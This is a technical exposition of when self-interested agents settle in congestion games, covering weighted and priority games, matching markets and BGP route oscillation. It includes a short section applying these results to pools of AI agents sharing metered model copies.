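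Agents that share tools have a stronger guarantee of settling than players in random games, because Milchtaich's theorem has no exceptions. A designer who knows only that agents dislike crowding can therefore rely on a random order of moves to make them settle, although this may be slow. If the agents use a lock, they should acquire it in random order rather than in a fixed rotation.

### Differences that leave a potential

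A game can have a potential even when its agents value the tools very differently. Suppose agent i's cost of using tool j is cⱼ(nⱼ) + bᵢⱼ, where the delay cⱼ(nⱼ) is the same for all the tool's users and bᵢⱼ is a fixed cost specific to that agent. For example, one agent may have to convert its files before using a tool, while another can start at once.

We get an exact potential by adding all the agents' current fixed costs to Rosenthal's potential Φ and reversing the sign of the total. When an agent moves, Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's delay, and the sum of the fixed costs changes by the same amount as that agent's fixed cost. In *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, Milchtaich (2009) credits this result to Facchini and colleagues and to Konishi and colleagues.

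*Congestion games with player-specific constants* (Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues, 2007) proves a more general version. If each agent uses one of several parallel resources, the game has a generalised ordinal potential whether the personal constant is added to the delay or multiplies it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which tool an agent prefers.

The result also covers agents that put different values on time and money. Suppose tool A is free and has a 10-second wait, while tool B costs 6 cents and has a 2-second wait. An agent that values a second at half a cent prefers A, and one that values it at 5 cents prefers B. Dividing each agent's total cost by its value of a second converts the cost to seconds, giving the common wait plus a fixed number that depends on the agent and the tool. The game therefore still has a potential, and the agents settle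 whatever order they move in.

Milchtaich's three agents don't fit this form because crowding on the same tool affects them differently. When agents 1 and 2 share tool 3, agent 1 receives 1 less than it would alone, but agent 2 receives only 1/2 less. Crowding also affects agent 2 more than the other user of tool 1, and agent 3 more than the other user of tool 2. Fixed costs and a single factor per agent can't account for this pattern.

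To predict whether a pool will cycle, we need to know whether crowding hurts some agents more on one tool and others more on another, not just whether agents prefer different tools. This might happen if one agent uses a search tool for urgent work and a code runner for background work, while another does the reverse.

### Games that are close to a potential game

Preferences that don't fit the formula exactly may still come close. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, define the distance δ between a game and a potential game as the largest difference, over all possible switches by a single agent, between the agent's gain in one game and its gain in the other. Finding the nearest exact potential game is a convex optimisation problem, which can be solved efficiently.

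Candogan and colleagues prove that if randomly chosen agents move one at a time and play better or best responses, they eventually reach and never leave a set of profiles where no agent can gain more than hδ by moving. Here h is the number of profiles in the game. The agents may keep moving within this set forever.

The proof uses the fact that gains around a loop sum to zero in an exact potential game. Suppose play keeps returning to a profile where some agent can gain α. That agent's move can start a loop of at most h profitable moves, so the gains around the loop sum to at least α. In the potential game, the gains from the same moves sum to zero, and each gain differs by at most δ between the two games, so α is at most hδ.

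The nearby game must have an exact potential, not just the FIP, because a tiny change can remove the FIP. Candogan and colleagues give this example, in which θ is a small positive number.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

Play always stops at (B, B). But if θ is replaced by −θ, agent 1 gains by leaving (B, B), and the four profiles form a cycle in which agent 2 gains up to 2 by moving. The original game has the finite improvement property (FIP), but it isn't close to any exact potential game because the sum of the gains around its loop is far from zero.

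*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler and Mertikopoulos, 2025) uses a related measure, "potentialness", to predict whether learning agents settle. In its experiments, games with higher potentialness were more likely to have an equilibrium, and common learning algorithms were more likely to converge in them. Potentialness fell as the number of agents or choices grew. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies a similar idea to traffic, where the game has an exact potential only if the two vehicles in every pair affect each other equally.

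### Agents whose preferences differ slightly

Suppose each agent's cost is within 0.01 seconds of a common delay plus any fixed cost of its own. An agent's gain from switching is the difference between two costs, so it is within 0.02 seconds of the gain in a potential game, and δ is at most 0.02. Large fixed costs don't increase δ, because the potential game can include them.

Three agents with three tools have 27 profiles, so they end up where no agent can gain more than 0.54 seconds by switching tools. But ten agents have 59,049 profiles, and the bound rises to almost 20 minutes, which is too large to be useful if waits last only seconds. The bound covers the worst case, a loop through every profile with the largest possible error at each step, so the agents may do much better in practice.

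Agents can also get a far better guarantee by ignoring small gains. If an agent moves only when it gains more than δ, its move is also profitable in the nearby potential game. The potential then rises at every move, so the agents must eventually stop, at a point where none can gain more than δ. In the example, agents that ignore gains of up to 0.02 seconds always settle if they move one at a time, regardless of their order or number.

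Milchtaich's three agents are not close to having a potential in this sense. Their gains around the cycle sum to 3/2 over six moves, so at least one gain must differ by 1/4 or more from its value in any exact potential game. With 27 profiles, the bound hδ is then at least 6.75, although no move in the cycle gains more than 1/3. A threshold still works here. If the agents ignore gains of 1/6 or less and take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, which kept them cycling from (2, 1, 1) before, they instead reach (3, 1, 2) in two moves, and each is the only user of its favourite tool.

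## Agents with larger requests or higher priority

Agents can also burden one another unequally, because some send larger requests or because a server puts some agents ahead of others. If only request sizes differ, the game keeps the finite improvement property (FIP) as long as each agent uses one server, everyone on a server has the same wait, and waits never fall as load grows. But if the agents also value the servers differently, there may be no equilibrium, in which case no order of moves lets them settle. Priority is less disruptive, because it causes cycles only when the ranking of agents varies between servers and the agents also have different preferences or need several resources at once.

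### Requests of different sizes

In a weighted congestion game, each agent has a weight, such as the amount of data it sends per minute, and the cost of a resource depends on the total weight of its users. Rosenthal's potential does not apply directly, because the number of users no longer determines the cost.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3 and share two equal servers. The wait at each server, in seconds, equals the total weight of the agents on it. All three agents start on server 1.

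| Move | Load on servers 1, 2 | Waits, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| start | 6, 0 | 6, 6, 6 |
| agent 1 to server 2 | 5, 1 | 5, 5, 1 |
| agent 3 to server 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 4, 2 |
| agent 1 to server 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

In every such game, each move lowers the list of waits at the first entry that changes. Suppose an agent leaves a server where it waited C seconds for one where it waits less. The agents it leaves behind now wait C seconds or less, the agents it joins wait the same time as it does, less than C, and no other agent's wait changes. So the number of agents who wait longer than C stays the same, and the number who wait exactly C falls. The same list can therefore never recur, so play must stop.

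The argument also works if some agents can't use some servers, or if a request counts for more on one server than on another. Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, note that a similar argument covers the case where every server's cost falls as its load grows, with the list sorted from lowest cost to highest.

A pool that contains both kinds of server may have no equilibrium. In an example by Harks and Klimm, agent 1 (weight 1) chooses server g or h, agent 2 (weight 2) chooses f or g, and agent 3 (weight 4) chooses f or h. Agent 1's cost on g is lower when agent 2 is there too, while the costs of f and h rise with load. When agent 2 is on g, agent 1 leaves h to join it. Agent 3 then moves from f to the vacated h, and agent 2 moves from g to the vacated f. With agent 2 gone from g, agent 1 returns to h, which drives agent 3 back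 to f and agent 2 back to g, and the sequence repeats. If all agents can use all servers, a mixed pool does have an equilibrium, but Harks and Klimm show that two agents can still cycle.

### Three agents with no equilibrium

With equal weights, agents who value tools differently always have an equilibrium, as the previous section explained. Milchtaich shows that an equilibrium may not exist when weights are unequal, even if every tool gets worse with load. His example has three agents, with weights 1, 2 and 3, and three resources. Let n be the total weight on a resource, including the agent's own.

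- Resource 3 pays 1/n to every user.
- Agent 1's alternative is resource 2, which pays it 1/(15n) + 1/4.
- Agent 2's alternative is also resource 2, which pays it 1/n − 3/20.
- Agent 3's alternative is resource 1, which pays it 2/(3n).

Each agent would receive −10 from its remaining resource, so it never uses it. Whether an agent prefers resource 3 depends on only one of the other two agents.

| Agent | Situation | Resource 3 pays | Alternative pays | Better choice |
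|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 3 is on resource 3 | at most 0.250 | at least 0.272 | alternative |
| 1 | agent 3 is elsewhere | at least 0.333 | at most 0.317 | resource 3 |
| 2 | agent 1 is on resource 3 | at most 0.333 | 0.350 | alternative |
| 2 | agent 1 is elsewhere | at least 0.200 | 0.183 | resource 3 |
| 3 | agent 2 is on resource 3 | at most 0.200 | 0.222 | alternative |
| 3 | agent 2 is elsewhere | at least 0.250 | 0.222 | resource 3 |

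So agent 1 wants to do the opposite of agent 3, agent 2 the opposite of agent 1, and agent 3 the opposite of agent 2, and no profile satisfies all three. If agent 1 is on resource 3, agent 2 must be off it and agent 3 on it, but then agent 1 wants to leave. If agent 1 is elsewhere, agent 2 must be on resource 3 and agent 3 off it, but then agent 1 wants to switch to it.

Suppose agents 1 and 3 are on resource 3 and agent 2 is on resource 2. Agent 1 leaves resource 3, agent 2 joins it, agent 3 leaves, agent 1 returns, agent 2 leaves and agent 3 returns. At every point in this loop exactly one agent can gain by moving, so the order of turns makes no difference. The only other combinations of these choices have all three agents on resource 3 or none, and any single profitable move from either leads into the loop. Random turns ended the previous section's three-agent cycle, but neither random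 turns nor inertia can end this one, because in every combination some agent can gain by moving.

The example needs three agents and three resources. Milchtaich shows that weighted games with only two resources still have the FIP, and that with two agents, sequences of best responses always end. He also describes a simulation by Cézilly and Boy of six foragers at two food patches, in which some fed twice as fast as others and all learned the value of each patch from experience. Averaged over 500 runs, their distribution quickly approached the equilibrium.

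If each agent adds its own fixed amount to a common delay, the game still has a potential when all agents have equal weights. With unequal weights, some four-agent games of this kind have no equilibrium, but all those with three or fewer agents have one.

### Large and small agents that need bundles

When agents need several resources at once, differences in size can rule out an equilibrium even if all agents have the same cost functions. Harks and Klimm describe three such examples, each with two agents choosing routes through a network. Libman and Orda (2001) and Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2005) each published one with agents of weights 1 and 2. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) found one whose costs are polynomials of degree at most two.

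A smaller example shows how this can happen. Agent 1 has weight 1 and agent 2 has weight 2. They share two databases, D1 and D2, and two search tools, S1 and S2. A database adds a delay of 2 seconds at load 3 and none at lower loads. A search tool adds 3 seconds at load 2 or more and none at load 1. Each cell gives agent 1's delay, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 uses D1 and S2 | Agent 2 uses D2 and S1 |
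|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses D1 and S1 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Agent 1 uses D2 and S2 | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |

The agents always share exactly one resource. Agent 1 would rather share a database, where it waits 2 seconds instead of 3. Agent 2 would rather share a search tool, because its own requests already slow the tool down and agent 1's arrival adds no further delay. One of them therefore always wants to switch.

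Harks and Klimm report two further results on such games. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that the matroid condition from the second section still guarantees an equilibrium for all non-decreasing costs, and that no weaker condition on the bundles does. Dunkel and Schulz showed that deciding whether a weighted game has an equilibrium is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method for doing so.

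### Which cost functions guarantee a potential

An operator may not know which agents will arrive or which bundles of resources they will need, but may control how delay depends on load. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, identify which cost functions guarantee that a potential function exists, whichever agents arrive and whichever bundles they need.

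They multiply each agent's cost by its weight, which doesn't change what the agent prefers, and apply the four-step loop test from the first section. Suppose agents with weights x and y share a resource that also carries a load z from others. The test requires

x [c(x + y + z) − c(x + z)] = y [c(x + y + z) − c(y + z)].

The first bracket is the harm that the agent of weight y does to the agent of weight x, and the second is the harm in the other direction. If cost is linear with slope a, the brackets are ay and ax, so both sides equal axy.

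The test fails if cost is the square of the load. When x = 1, y = 2 and z = 0, the larger agent raises the smaller one's cost from 1 to 9, and the smaller raises the larger one's from 4 to 9. These harms of 8 and 5 become 8 and 10 when multiplied by the weights. Other fixed multipliers don't work either, because the ratio of the two harms depends on the other load on the resource. It is 8 to 5 when z = 0 and 48 to 25 when z = 10. If cost grows exponentially, however, extra load multiplies both harms by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed.

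Harks and colleagues prove that these are the only possibilities. They consider any set of cost functions and all the weighted congestion games that use costs from it.

- Every such game has an exact potential if and only if every function in the set is affine, that is, of the form aL + b, where L is the load. This assumes only that each function is bounded on every closed and bounded range of positive loads.
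- Every such game has a weighted potential if and only if all the functions are affine, or all have the form a·exp(φL) + b with the same φ. This assumes that the functions are continuous.

The constants a and b may differ between resources. The first result also holds when request sizes differ by resource, if each agent's cost on a resource is multiplied by the size of its request there. In that setting, exponential costs no longer guarantee even a weighted potential.

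The theorem states when every game in a class has a potential, so a particular game may have one without meeting the theorem's conditions. Harks and colleagues construct a cost function that isn't affine but gives an exact potential whenever three agents have weights 1, 2 and 5. The theorem also doesn't cover looser kinds of potential. With quadratic costs, a game in which each agent uses one server may have no weighted potential, but it still has the FIP by the argument from sorted waits.

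When agents need bundles, settling for a weaker guarantee allows few additional cost functions. Harks and Klimm prove that for continuous costs and three or more agents, the same two classes are the only ones that guarantee an equilibrium in every game, and the only ones that guarantee the FIP. The standard queueing delay 1/(u − L), where u is capacity, is in neither class, so some three-agent game with this delay on every resource has no equilibrium. For two agents, an equilibrium is guaranteed if all cost functions are monotonic and any two non-constant ones differ only by a constant factor and an added constant.

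The difficulty comes from agents large enough to change the load noticeably. A tiny agent does harm equal to its weight times the slope of the cost function, so weighting the harms makes them equal for any cost function. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) finds that when tiny agents contribute unequally to congestion and a single total measures that congestion, rescaling each agent's costs always gives a potential game.

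Agents can also settle by ignoring small gains. *Approximate pure nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* shows that play converges if agents move only when they can cut their cost by more than a certain factor. That factor is at most 3/2 for concave costs, which rise ever more slowly with load, and 4/3 for quadratic costs.

### One ranking for all servers

When agents have different priorities, a higher-ranked agent can delay a lower-ranked one, but not the reverse. *A Unified Approach to Congestion Games and Two-Sided Markets* (Ackermann, Goldberg and colleagues, 2008) models servers that each rank the agents, possibly with ties. Each server serves only the highest-ranked agents present, whose delay depends on how many of them there are, and the others wait indefinitely.

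Suppose each agent uses one server and all servers rank the agents in the same priority tiers. Lower tiers don't affect the top tier, so its agents play an ordinary congestion game and settle. The second tier then faces fixed conditions and settles too, followed by each lower tier in turn. Ackermann and colleagues show that all the agents settle within a polynomial number of rounds, where a round gives every agent at least one chance to move.

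The same reasoning gives a potential, which is a list of Rosenthal's Φ values, one for each tier from the top down, each computed with the positions of higher tiers fixed. A profitable move lowers the entry for the mover's tier and leaves the entries above it unchanged. It may raise entries further down, but the list still decreases in lexicographic order because the first entry that changes goes down. Lower tiers may have to settle again after a higher tier moves, but only finitely often.

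### Rankings that differ by server

An agent may have priority on one server and not on another. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the game still has a potential if each agent uses one server and all agents have the same delay functions. They list the delays from shortest to longest, putting higher priority first among equal delays. A server that serves k agents contributes its delays for 1, 2, ..., k agents, plus an infinite delay for each agent it turns away.

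An agent that moves for a gain adds an entry with a shorter delay than the one it leaves. If it outranks the agents at its new server, it displaces them and becomes the only one served. Its better-ranked entry then replaces theirs at the front of that server's list. Every entry the move removes therefore comes later in the overall order than the entry it adds, so the list decreases at the first entry that changes.

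In most real queues, lower-ranked callers wait longer but not forever. In *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities*, Takazawa (2024) lets an agent's delay depend on how many higher-ranked agents and how many agents of equal rank use the server. For example, if a server breaks ties at random, an agent with two higher-ranked callers and two others at its own rank is fourth in line on average. Takazawa proves that a potential still exists, even when rankings differ between servers, if an agent's delay never gets shorter when callers are added or when callers of equal rank are moved above it. If the agents also have different delay functions, an equilibrium still exists, but there may be no potential.

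Bundles can bring cycles back. Ackermann and colleagues give an example with two agents and four resources.

- Agent 1 needs a or d. Agent 2 needs one of a and c, plus one of b and d.
- Agent 2 has priority on a, and the agents are equal on d.
- The delays for a single user are 1 on a, 3 on b, 1 on c and 2 on d. If both use d, each waits 4.

Suppose agent 1 uses d and agent 2 uses a and d. Agent 2 switches to b and c, cutting its delay from 5 to 4. Agent 1 moves to a, cutting its delay from 2 to 1. Agent 2 returns to a and d, which cuts its delay from 4 to 3 and displaces agent 1. Agent 1 then goes back to d. All four moves are best responses.

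The cycle occurs only if agent 2 replaces both resources at once. Ackermann and colleagues show that in games with matroid bundles, a potential exists if agents make only changes they could carry out one resource at a time, gaining at each step. Agent 2 would then first replace d with b and keep a. Its delay would again fall from 5 to 4, but agent 1 would have no reason to leave d, and play would stop.

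### When agents and servers choose each other

If servers rank agents differently, and agents rank servers differently, the game becomes a two-sided matching market. In its simplest form, each server serves one agent and switches to a new agent only if it ranks that agent above its current one. An equilibrium is a stable matching, in which no agent and server both rank each other above their current partners. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists.

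Donald Knuth showed in 1976 that better responses can still cycle. *Uncoordinated Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Ackermann, Goldberg and colleagues, 2010) gives a cycle of best responses with three agents and three servers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | server 2 | server 3 | server 1 |
| Agent 2 | server 1 | server 2 | server 3 |
| Agent 3 | server 3 | server 1 | server 2 |
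| Server 1 | agent 1 | agent 3 | agent 2 |
| Server 2 | agent 2 | agent 1 | agent 3 |
| Server 3 | agent 1 | agent 2 | agent 3 |

At the start, agent 2 has server 2, agent 3 has server 3, and agent 1 has none.

1. Agent 1 takes server 3 from agent 3.
2. Agent 2 moves to server 1, which is free.
3. Agent 3 takes server 1 from agent 2.
4. Agent 1 moves to server 2, which is free.
5. Agent 2 takes server 2 from agent 1.
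6. Agent 3 moves to server 3, which is free, and play is back at the start.

If agent 2 had moved first, it would have gone to server 1. Agent 1 would then have taken server 2, and every agent would have had its first choice.

Such escapes always exist. Alvin Roth and John Vande Vate proved in 1990 that better responses in random order reach a stable matching with probability 1. Ackermann and colleagues prove the same for best responses, using a path of at most 2nm moves for n agents and m servers. In the first half of the path, only agents that already have a server may move. Once none of them can improve, any agent may move. An agent without a server then either takes a free one or displaces another agent, so no server's position ever gets worse, and each server's position can improve at most n times.

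This second half also shows that a restart helps, because if no agent has a server at the start, every sequence of best responses stops within nm moves, whatever order the agents move in.

From other starting points, random play can take exponentially long. In one family of markets that Ackermann and colleagues study, each agent's favourite server ranks that agent last, its second favourite ranks it second from last, and so on. A matching is stable only if all agents have their first choice, or all have their second, and so on. When 15/16 of the agents have, say, their third choice but some agent has no server, random moves that shrink this group are at least 3.5 times as likely as moves that enlarge it or give every agent a server. The agents therefore drift away from stability whenever they come close, and with a probability that approaches 1 as the market grows, they need exponentially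 many moves. Random best responses can also take exponentially long, though the proof requires a specially chosen start.

Agents settle much faster if both sides value a match equally, for example when a server prefers the agents it can serve fastest and agents want fast service. In these correlated markets, random better or best responses reach a stable matching in expected polynomial time.

For more general markets, *Paths to stable allocations* (2012) presents an algorithm that reaches a stable outcome through better responses in polynomial time, but the algorithm chooses the order of moves. In *Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings* (2024), agents follow a learning rule without such coordination. Once their behaviour is close enough to a stable matching, they converge to it at an exponential rate. In general markets, this result doesn't cover how long they take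 to get that close.

### Token quotas and paid tiers

These results suggest how pools of AI agents might behave when providers meter tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or sell priority. The cases below are simplified models and don't describe any provider's scheduler.

Suppose several agents share a few copies of the same model, and each copy gets slower as the total number of tokens its users send per minute rises. An agent's weight is its token rate. If each agent uses one copy and cares only about delay, the agents settle when they move one at a time, no matter how unequal their requests are. If the copies run different models and the agents weigh speed against quality differently, the game may resemble Milchtaich's. A lock or a random order might then not help, and the operator would have to change the game itself, for example by limiting the agents to two options.

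Splitting large requests into equal pieces may help, but only if each piece chooses its copy independently. An agent that places all its pieces to minimise their combined cost still acts as one large agent. Harks and Klimm cite Rosenthal's early result that games may have no equilibrium when agents divide their load into whole units.

If agents also need bundles of resources, such as a model and a search tool, the operator could make delay rise linearly with token use. Agents that care only about delay would then settle, whatever their sizes and bundles, by the theorem of Harks and colleagues. Delay in ordinary queues doesn't rise linearly near capacity, so the operator might have to deliberately slow requests at lower loads.

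Paid tiers fit the common-ranking model if a provider puts premium callers ahead of standard ones on every copy. Premium agents settle first, then standard agents. This works even if requests differ in size, as long as each agent uses one copy and agents in the same tier on a copy have the same delay. While one tier moves, the load from higher tiers stays fixed, so the argument from sorted waits applies within each tier. But standard agents may have to rearrange every time a premium agent arrives, leaves or changes copies, and on a busy service they may never settle.

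An agent may also pay for priority with one provider and use another's free tier. When requests are the same size, such differences in priority don't cause cycles by themselves if the agents care only about delay and each uses one provider at a time. If the agents also prefer different models, they may cycle as in a matching market, but they would eventually settle if they took turns at random. If each copy serves a single agent, the operator could also release all the assignments and let the agents choose again one at a time, each taking the best copy that will accept it.

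## Networks that rank whole routes: the Border Gateway Protocol

The internet consists of thousands of independently run networks, each choosing its own routes through the others. Because each network can rank routes as it likes, their game may have no potential, or even no equilibrium. Routing still settles most of the time. The usual explanation is that networks prefer to send traffic through their paying customers, which rules out the circular preferences that cause endless cycling.

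### How networks choose routes

Networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network that can reach a destination announces this to its neighbours, with a list of the networks along the route. A neighbour discards the route if it is already on the list, since traffic would loop. Otherwise it compares the route with those from its other neighbours, uses the one it ranks highest, adds itself to the list, and announces the result to whichever neighbours its operator chooses. Operators set the rankings, and route length only breaks ties. Huston (2026) explains in *BGP Updates in 2025* that BGP converges by passing on updates for as long as they improve on a network's current route. The rankings don't depend on traffic, so the feedback from delay readings that disturbed the ARPANET does not arise.

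Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, reduce this process to the stable paths problem. It deals with one destination at a time and consists of

- a graph whose points are the networks and whose lines are the links between them, with the destination as point 0;
- for each other network, a list of the routes to 0 that it permits;
- for each network, a ranking of its permitted routes, with "no route" in last place.

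A network can use a permitted route only if the next network on that route currently uses the rest of it. A solution gives every network its highest-ranked available route, given the routes the others use. It is therefore an equilibrium of a game in which each network chooses a neighbour to carry its traffic. Griffin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method for doing so.

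### Three networks with no equilibrium

Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 are linked in a ring, in clockwise order, and each also has a direct link to the destination. Each network's first choice is the route through the next network clockwise and then over that network's direct link. Its second choice is its own direct link, and its third is the longer route through both other networks.

Start with network 1 going through network 2, and the other two using their direct links.

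| Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| via 2 | direct | direct | network 2 switches to its first choice, via 3 |
| via 2 | via 3 | direct | network 1 now has the long route, so it goes direct |
| direct | via 3 | direct | network 3 switches to its first choice, via 1 |
| direct | via 3 | via 1 | network 2 now has the long route, so it goes direct |
| direct | direct | via 1 | network 1 switches to its first choice, via 2 |
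| via 2 | direct | via 1 | network 3 now has the long route, so it goes direct |

The last move restores the first row. As with Milchtaich's three agents of unequal weight, each network's best response is to do the opposite of the next one. The game therefore has no equilibrium and no potential, and neither a lock nor random turns can make the networks settle.

Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin (1996), in *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing*, described the mirror image of this example when engineers widely believed that BGP always converged. They reproduced the oscillation in a laboratory with publicly available BGP software. It occurs regardless of the starting routes and message delays. They also pointed out that packets could circle among the three networks indefinitely if forwarding kept pace with the route changes.

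The example depends on the networks ranking whole routes. Network 1 prefers to go through network 2 when network 2 goes direct, but not when network 2 goes through network 3. If network 1 ranked routes only by the next neighbour, it would stay with network 2 in the second row. Network 3 would then have to stay on its direct link, because network 1's route would already pass through network 3, and play would stop.

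### Two networks that cycle only when moves overlap

Suppose there are just two networks, and each prefers going through the other to using its direct link. Griffin and colleagues call this example DISAGREE. We can give a network 2 points for its first choice, 1 for its direct link and 0 for no working route. Each cell shows network 1's payoff, network 2's payoff and an exact potential P.

| | Network 2 direct | Network 2 via 1 |
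|---|---|---|
| Network 1 direct | 1, 1 (P = 0) | 1, 2 (P = 1) |
| Network 1 via 2 | 2, 1 (P = 1) | 0, 0 (P = 0) |

In each of the two equilibria, one network uses its direct link and the other sends its traffic through that network. If the networks take turns, they settle after at most one move. But if both start on their direct links and switch together, each sends its traffic to the other and none of it arrives. If they then return to their direct links together, the cycle starts again.

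The two networks cycle because of timing, so a random delay before each update would eventually let one move alone and end the cycle. Preferences make the three networks cycle, even if they take turns perfectly and learn of each change instantly, so only a change in the rankings can stop them. One network putting its direct link first is enough, and Varadhan and colleagues suggest this remedy for a network that detects an oscillation. If network 1 does so, network 3 goes through it, network 2 goes direct, and no network can switch to a route it ranks higher.

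BGP routers can also suppress routes that change too often. Griffin and colleagues note that if preferences conflict, this slows the oscillation but does not stop it.

### Dispute wheels

Griffin and colleagues trace both kinds of cycling to a pattern they call a dispute wheel. The destination is the hub, and two or more networks u₁, …, uₖ sit around the rim. Each uᵢ has a spoke Qᵢ, which is a permitted route to the destination, and a path Rᵢ along the rim to the next network. Each uᵢ also permits the route that follows Rᵢ and then the next network's spoke, and ranks that route at least as high as its own spoke. In both examples, the direct links are the spokes and the links between the networks are the rim.

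If the rankings contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one equilibrium. The networks reach it from any starting point and in any order of updates, as long as every message eventually arrives and is processed. This still holds after any number of links fail. It also holds when updates overlap or rely on stale information, cases the finite improvement property (FIP) does not cover. The guarantee requires a single equilibrium, because Jaggard and colleagues' non-convergence theorem shows that BGP can oscillate in any network with two or more equilibria.

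To see why the condition works, we can build the equilibrium outwards from the destination.

1. Begin with a settled group that contains only the destination.
2. Find a network outside the group whose best route, given the routes of the settled networks, goes straight into the group without crossing another unsettled network. Nothing the unsettled networks do can remove this route or offer a better one, so the network settles on it and joins the group.
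3. Repeat until every network that can reach the destination has joined.

The process can get stuck only if there is a dispute wheel. When it is stuck, every network with a permitted route straight into the group prefers one that first crosses other unsettled networks. The last unsettled network on that preferred route can also go straight into the group, so it too prefers a route through others. If we keep following these preferences, we eventually return to a network we have already visited, and the path we have traced contains a dispute wheel.

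Networks settle in this order even when they update simultaneously. Once the settled networks' final announcements have arrived and old ones have cleared, the next network's best route is available whatever the unsettled networks do. Premium agents settle before standard ones for a similar reason.

Rankings based on cost never contain a wheel if every link has a positive cost. In a wheel, the cost of Rᵢ plus the cost of Qᵢ₊₁ would be at most the cost of Qᵢ. Adding these inequalities around the wheel cancels the costs of the spokes and leaves a total rim cost of zero or less, which is impossible. Networks that always choose the shortest route therefore settle, but many other rankings are also free of wheels.

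Networks can settle even when a dispute wheel exists, but the failure of one link may then prevent them from settling. In an example by Griffin and colleagues, four networks have a single equilibrium because one of them most prefers its own direct link. If that link fails, no equilibrium remains.

### The commercial rules of Gao and Rexford

An operator can't easily check for wheels, because that requires every network's rankings, and many networks keep theirs private. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) gives conditions for stable routing that don't require networks to reveal their rankings. It distinguishes customers, which pay a provider for access to the rest of the internet, from peers, which exchange traffic between their own customers for free.

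- A network prefers every route through a customer to every route through a peer or provider.
- It announces all its routes to its customers, but announces only its own addresses and its customers' routes to peers and providers.
- No network is a direct or indirect provider of one of its own providers.

Networks remain free to rank the routes within each class. The first rule is also in their financial interest, since a network doesn't have to pay a customer to carry its traffic.

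Gao and Rexford prove that these conditions guarantee convergence, because they let the networks settle in two waves in which no network's choice depends on one that settles later. The first wave moves up from the destination to its providers, then to their providers, and so on. Each of these networks has a route through a customer, and its choice depends only on customers that have already settled. The second wave moves down from providers to customers and covers the networks that have no customer route. When each of these networks chooses, its providers have already settled, and so have any peers whose announcements could affect it.

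The three networks in the ring can't satisfy these rules. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three. Each network prefers its clockwise neighbour to this customer, so the first rule requires the neighbour to be a customer too. But then 2 would be a customer of 1, 3 a customer of 2, and 1 a customer of 3, which the third rule forbids.

BGP does not enforce these rules. *On incremental deployability* (2018) attributes the general stability of internet routing to common practice and notes that networks may adopt other policies at any time.

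### Oscillation inside a single network

Operators have recorded persistent oscillation in live networks, but the best-documented cases arise between routers of the same network. McPherson, Gill and colleagues (2002) describe these cases in *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition*, which they wrote to warn operators.

These cases involve the multi-exit discriminator (MED), a number with which a neighbouring network marks its preferred entry point for traffic. Routers compare MEDs only between routes through the same neighbour, and they choose between routes through different neighbours by taking the one with the lower internal cost. In large networks, many routers receive only the routes that certain central routers currently use.

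In a simplified version of their main example, router A can reach neighbour X at a cost of 5 and neighbour Y at a cost of 4. Router B can reach Y at a cost of 12, through an entry point that Y prefers. Using the other router's route adds 1 to the cost.

1. A uses its route through Y, which is cheaper than X, and announces it.
2. B prefers its own route through Y because of the MED, and announces that.
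3. A now knows of a route with a better MED, so it rules out its own route through Y. B's route would cost it 13, so it switches to X at a cost of 5.
4. B hears of the route through X, which costs it 6 instead of 12. It switches to that route and withdraws its own.

A no longer has B's route available and returns to Y at a cost of 4. The routers move one at a time, and at each point only one has an incentive to move, as in matching pennies. But A prefers Y at 4 to X at 5 when these are the only options and reverses its choice when a third route appears, so its behaviour doesn't come from a fixed ranking of routes. Griffin and colleagues leave such internal rules out of their model.

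McPherson and colleagues recommend giving links between groups of routers higher metrics than links within a group. If the link between A and B had a metric of 8 instead of 1, B would keep its own route and play would stop. *Solutions for BGP Persistent Route Oscillation* (Walton, Retana and colleagues, 2016) reports that MEDs played a part in virtually all known persistent oscillations of this internal kind. The standard it sets out has the central routers announce other routes besides the one they use. In the example, A would then always know about B's route, so it would stay with X.

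### How often independent networks oscillate

There is much less evidence of cycling caused by conflicts between independent networks. In 1996, Varadhan and colleagues knew of no such case in the live internet, though they expected the risk to grow as commercial policies became more varied. Gao and Rexford wrote in 2001 that such cycling had not happened yet, and suggested that common commercial practice might be the reason. A year later, Griffin and colleagues said it was unknown whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability others had observed. *Network-Destabilizing Attacks* (2012) calls it surprising that no false route announcement was known to have made BGP oscillate, given how delicate the conditions for stability are.

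Long runs of updates are common. *Long-Lasting Sequences of BGP Updates* (Candela, 2021) examined about 30 billion updates from 172 observation points. Almost 30% belonged to sequences that lasted more than a week, and these sequences affected about a quarter of all announced address blocks. APNIC's *BGP in 2022* (2023) suggests that some persistent instability in IPv6, the newer part of the internet's address system, may come from routes that fail to converge.

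These figures don't measure how much of the instability comes from conflicting preferences. A link that repeatedly fails and recovers also produces a long run of updates, and Varadhan and colleagues warn that counting updates isn't enough to distinguish the two causes. To identify a dispute wheel, researchers would need to know how the networks involved rank their routes.

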